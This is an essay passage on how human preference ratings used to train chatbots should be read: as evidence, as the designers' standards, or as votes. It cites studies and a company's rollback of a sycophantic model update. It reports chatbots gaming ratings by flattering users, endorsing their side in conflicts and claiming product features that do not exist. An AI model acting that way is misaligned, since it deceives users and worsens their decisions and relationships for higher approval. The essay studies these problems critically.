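Suppose 101 raters compare two answers about the dose of a drug, and 61 of them, or about 60%, prefer answer A. Assume that exactly one answer is right and that each rater independently picks it with probability 0.6. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent raters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each does better than chance. The 98% is the chance of success before anyone counts the ratings. Once we know the margin, we can say more. If A and B seemed equally likely to be right at the start, the odds in favour of A are now

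$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{61-40} = 1.5^{21} \approx 5{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

A split of 51 to 50 would give odds of only 1.5 to 1, the same as asking one person. With a split of 61 to 40, the designers can confidently train the chatbot to give answer A and treat the other 40 ratings as noise.

Now suppose the two answers differ in whether the chatbot gives an opinion on a political controversy, and the ratings are votes. The 40 people who preferred B made no mistake, and the 98% figure no longer applies, because there is no right answer for the majority to find. Majority rule may still be a fair way to decide. As Coyne notes, people have more reason to accept it when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. Calculating the majority's accuracy doesn't address the complaint of a group that loses every time.

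The calculation also assumes that raters judge independently and do better than chance. If answer B is wrong but flattering, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it, the majority will be wrong 98% of the time, and adding raters would raise that figure.

Much of the disagreement between raters probably reflects real differences in what they want rather than noise. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% made it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to include unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety limits should be. The answers averaged 40 words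 and came from English-speaking online workers, so they show first thoughts rather than settled convictions. Still, two raters who both want the truth could pick different answers without either being careless.

### When could a model replace the raters?

On the evidence reading, human ratings lose their value when they can no longer improve a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right about drug doses 99% of the time, and its errors and the raters' errors are all independent. A single rater who is right 60% of the time could not justify overruling it. But if 101 such raters split 57 to 44 against the model, the odds in the majority's favour would be $1.5^{13}$, or about 195 to 1, which outweighs the model's 99 to 1. As with combined forecasts of enjoyment, a less accurate source can still help if its errors are different enough. Real raters share many misconceptions, so a real majority would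 deserve less weight.

Researchers also have to establish that the model is right 99% of the time. For doses, they can check its answers against clinical evidence. If their only check is what raters say, they can show that the model predicts ratings well, but not that it is more accurate than the raters.

On the extension reading, raters apply the designers' standards, and models already do part of that job. In a method called constitutional AI, designers write down principles and a language model judges which answers follow them. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback worked about as well as human ratings, or better, on standard tests and cost much less. Designers who only want their standards applied lose nothing by using a model that applies them more faithfully than people do.

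On the authority reading, even a model that predicts the ratings perfectly can't settle which answer is better, because a prediction of what people would decide isn't their decision. Similarly, correctly predicting that a patient would consent doesn't give a doctor the patient's consent. A company could still use the model to find out which questions divide the public and are therefore worth putting to a vote.

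Most raters, however, are contractors who represent nobody, so replacing them with a model takes no vote away from the public. A company that wants its chatbot's behaviour to have public authority could let a representative group choose the principles and then have a model apply them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a language model on principles gathered from members of the public. The people who choose the principles don't have to rate thousands of answers, but they would need a way to object if the model applied the principles badly.

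### When users rate answers to their own questions

A user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up combines several of these roles. She is the best judge of whether she liked the answer, and she has some claim to decide how a chatbot speaks to her. But if she asked for advice, its value depends on what happens when she follows it, which she can only predict. The answer she is rating may also have distorted that prediction. She may sincerely rate the same answer one way before she knows the outcome and another way after, so the conflict is between two of her ratings rather than between her clicks and her stated wishes.

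In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both ratings in a study of 200 people. Participants had to buy a product that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn each product's features only by asking a chatbot. One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what the customer would find out later. A language model playing the customer supplied these training ratings, and the human participants then tested the chatbots.

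| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally at first. Training on immediate ratings had taught one to raise customers' expectations, sometimes by claiming features the product lacked. Rating the chatbot after a simulated outcome removes the reward for this, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised. The result doesn't require a theory of what is good for people, since the customers changed their own ratings once they learned a relevant fact. Shopping is an easy case, though, because the requirement was fixed and a buyer soon finds out whether the product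 meets it.

Personal advice is harder to judge. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those with the flattering chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, by 9% according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

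So people can give high ratings to an answer that makes a quarrel harder to mend. The answer may not have been bad for the user, who may have been right or may be better off without the other person. The damage is clearest in the experiments with invented conflicts, where independent readers had judged the user's side to be in the wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on users' own lives in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who talked to a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one. When 500 other people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed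 to understand them. The loss of satisfaction is small, and the people who chose the flattering chatbot had not spent three weeks with it. Some might accept the loss for conversations they found comforting.

Waiting for users to regret an answer doesn't solve the problem either, because a later rating corrects only the mistakes they discover. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it drafted and then regretting it. But they were above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because those users didn't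 know it was false.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may also reflect a real wish to hand over some decisions. A reward model also doesn't have to reproduce users' ratings. They tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over users' judgments. Choosing the answers the model scored highest didn't make this behaviour much more or less common.

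### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's preferences are the wrong goal for training a general-purpose assistant. In most ratings, the rater applies a standard chosen by the designers, such as how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than saying what she wants for herself. On this view, her preference "merely" serves as data about the standard.

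According to the paper, what users want for themselves is no better as a goal, because their wants depend on context, change over time and adapt to bad circumstances. A system that tries to satisfy those wants might change them instead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a measure of satisfied preferences can't be used to distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want. Users' wants also don't cover everything that matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether it should.

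The paper proposes that a system should instead meet the standards for its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, helps her make hard choices without pretending that one option is best, and refuses to harm others for her. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

A defender of preferences can reply that people who negotiate what a good assistant should do are expressing preferences about assistants, and that their agreement is worth having only if they understand it. The goal could then be to satisfy people's informed preferences about assistants, which would probably rule out flattery and lies about televisions. The paper accepts that informed preferences are a partial solution, and that learning from ratings works for narrow tasks such as planning a trip.

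This reply is convincing about flattery but less so about systems that change what people value. Suppose a woman spends years confiding in a chatbot and gradually stops caring about having close friends. Her earlier and later preferences may both be well informed, as with the choice to have a child, so more information doesn't decide between them. A standard that forbids manipulation can rule out some ways of changing her, whichever preferences she ends up with. But people also disagree about which influences count as manipulation.

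### What the laboratories' documents support

OpenAI treats user ratings mainly as evidence. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, which probably made the problem worse. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and the company released it although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI concluded that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which is how a company would normally speak of evidence rather than votes.

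The same document lists whether users like an answer as one consideration, alongside correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its guide to intended behaviour, which it revises as it learns about users' needs and hears from the public. Judging answers against a document the company wrote fits the extension reading. Anthropic's practice looks similar. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked there, write that developers now often generate training data from written specifications or constitutions, though human feedback remains central. They also treat users' approval as a signal that may be wrong about users' long-term interests.

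Authority comes up mostly when the laboratories discuss who should write the rules. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, report a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones deciding how language models behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and made changes where the two disagreed. OpenAI ran the survey and wrote the changes, so this was closer to a consultation than a vote. On Coyne's account, the respondents would have had authority only if the company had agreed to give weight to their answers even where it thought those answers were wrong.
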